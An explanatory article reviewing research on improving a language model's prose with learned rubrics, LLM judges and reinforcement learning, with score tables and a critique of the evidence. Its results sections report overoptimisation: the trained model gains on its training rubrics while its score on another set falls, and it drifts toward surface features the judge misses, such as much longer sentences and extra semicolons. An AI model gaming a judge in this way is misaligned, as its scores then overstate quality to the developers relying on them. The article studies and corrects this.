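
| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
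| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After one round, the model outscored the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. This is much like the overoptimisation in OpenAI's summaries. The second round reversed the drop, which is a good reason to update the rubrics as the policy changes. On the third set, which it had never trained on, the model improved from 8.4 to 9.6 and tied with Claude 5.5 Opus.

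The second set also scored most of the other companies' models above the human authors. Li and colleagues had learned it by looking for faults in their own partly trained model, and the other models evidently didn't share those faults. A rubric learned this way lists one model's current weaknesses, so it is unlikely to work as a general test of good writing.

### The strength of the judge

A good rubric doesn't help if the judge can't apply it. The table shows the gap between expert writing and Muse Spark's when four judges used the same learned rubrics. A negative number means the judge preferred Muse Spark's version.

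| Judge | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion parameters) | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

The smallest judge did well on papers, perhaps because it is easy to see whether an abstract contains a formula that belongs elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether a passage of fiction keeps the author's voice, and on fiction the same judge preferred the machine-written text. The self-training in Rubric Curriculum RL relies on even smaller judges, though they only have to rank a model's own drafts.

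The optimiser matters too. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 both found rubrics that favoured the experts, while Muse Spark struggled to.

Li and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia gains were small because the training judge, Qwen3.8, was too weak. Their figures make this explanation hard to separate from others, since Qwen3.8 detected 42% of the gap that GPT-5.6 did on Wikipedia and 49% on stories, where training worked very well. A simpler possibility is that a 27-billion-parameter model may lack the facts an encyclopedia section needs, however well it learns to write, particularly because the researchers deliberately favoured little-read articles.

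### Correcting the surface with code

Training on the story rubrics also changed the prose in ways the judge missed. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the novelists averaged 17. Semicolons became nearly ten times as common, and the passages had fewer paragraphs.

Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by a second score for 12 surface features, which a program can measure exactly. Each feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of its value in the novelist's own passage. Beyond that, the mark falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations.

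Suppose the novelist's sentences average 17 words, the draft's average 27, and the standard deviation is 5. The draft is two standard deviations away, so if the minimum is zero, it earns 0.67 for sentence length. With full marks on the other 11 features, its surface score is 0.97, which lowers a rubric score of 8 to 7.8.

| Feature | Novelists | Before training | Rubrics only | Rubrics and code |
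|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code brought the prose closer to the novelists' without lowering the rubric score. A developer who wants fewer similes could add their frequency as another feature, but it would have little influence as one of 13, so it might need a separate weight.

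### How far to trust the results

Only the researchers compared the trained model's writing with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's version by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories. They found that the original model often put too much into a section of a paper, and that its fiction matched the novelist's style poorly and used weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

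Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few comparisons, but the judges may have been biased. The comparisons were blind, but the researchers knew what their rubrics rewarded, and sentences twice as long may have shown them which story came from the trained model. Authors judging sections of their own papers know the subject well, but they may favour whatever sounds most like what they wrote.

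Meta had first presented the work in September, when Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Slop is a common name for poor machine-written text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgments. Li and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call the comparisons small and preliminary and acknowledge that the rubrics may be biased towards their own model.

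The comparisons also leave out the expert's own passage, so we don't know how close readers think the model has come to it. Another missing baseline is a model fine-tuned to imitate the same expert texts, which would be a simpler way to use them. Without it, we can't tell how much the learned rubrics and reinforcement learning added.

### Admired writing and good writing

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at imitating an author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words in which GPT-4o and graduates of leading creative writing programmes imitated famous authors. Other readers from such programmes strongly preferred the human passages when GPT-4o was only prompted. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, these readers preferred its passages in about 74% of comparisons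 on faithfulness to the author's style and 58% on writing quality.

Learning from admired books improved the quality of the writing as well as its imitation of style, partly by removing clichés. But the advantage in quality was much smaller than the advantage in style, so these readers could distinguish writing well from matching an admired author, even though the two are related.

The experts also disagreed with general readers. A second group, of 516 college-educated people, preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, though only on quality. An LLM judge that favours machine-written prose may therefore be closer to popular taste than the comparison with experts suggests. In a popular fiction app, that preference might not be a fault.

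RL-XAR's definition of an expert is also narrow. Its story rubrics come from public-domain novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, so they reflect prose habits that are mostly about a century old. The first rubrics were learned from the 13 papers that Muse Spark rated highest out of 400, so a language model selected the expert writing that was meant to correct language models' taste.

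Prizes aren't a perfect guide either. Spangher and colleagues recount a 1975 experiment in which someone retyped *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's National Book Award winner, and submitted it under a pseudonym. The publisher Houghton Mifflin admired the style but rejected the book.

Still, comparing a model's writing with admired work is a reasonable way to look for faults that judges overlook, and a developer can choose that work to suit the goal. To get less sentimental endings, the developer could collect restrained endings that readers like and have the model write its own for the same stories. The clearest difference the optimiser finds might be sentence length, but its meta-prompt is in plain English, so the developer can read it before training and add a criterion for sentimentality by hand if it lacks one.
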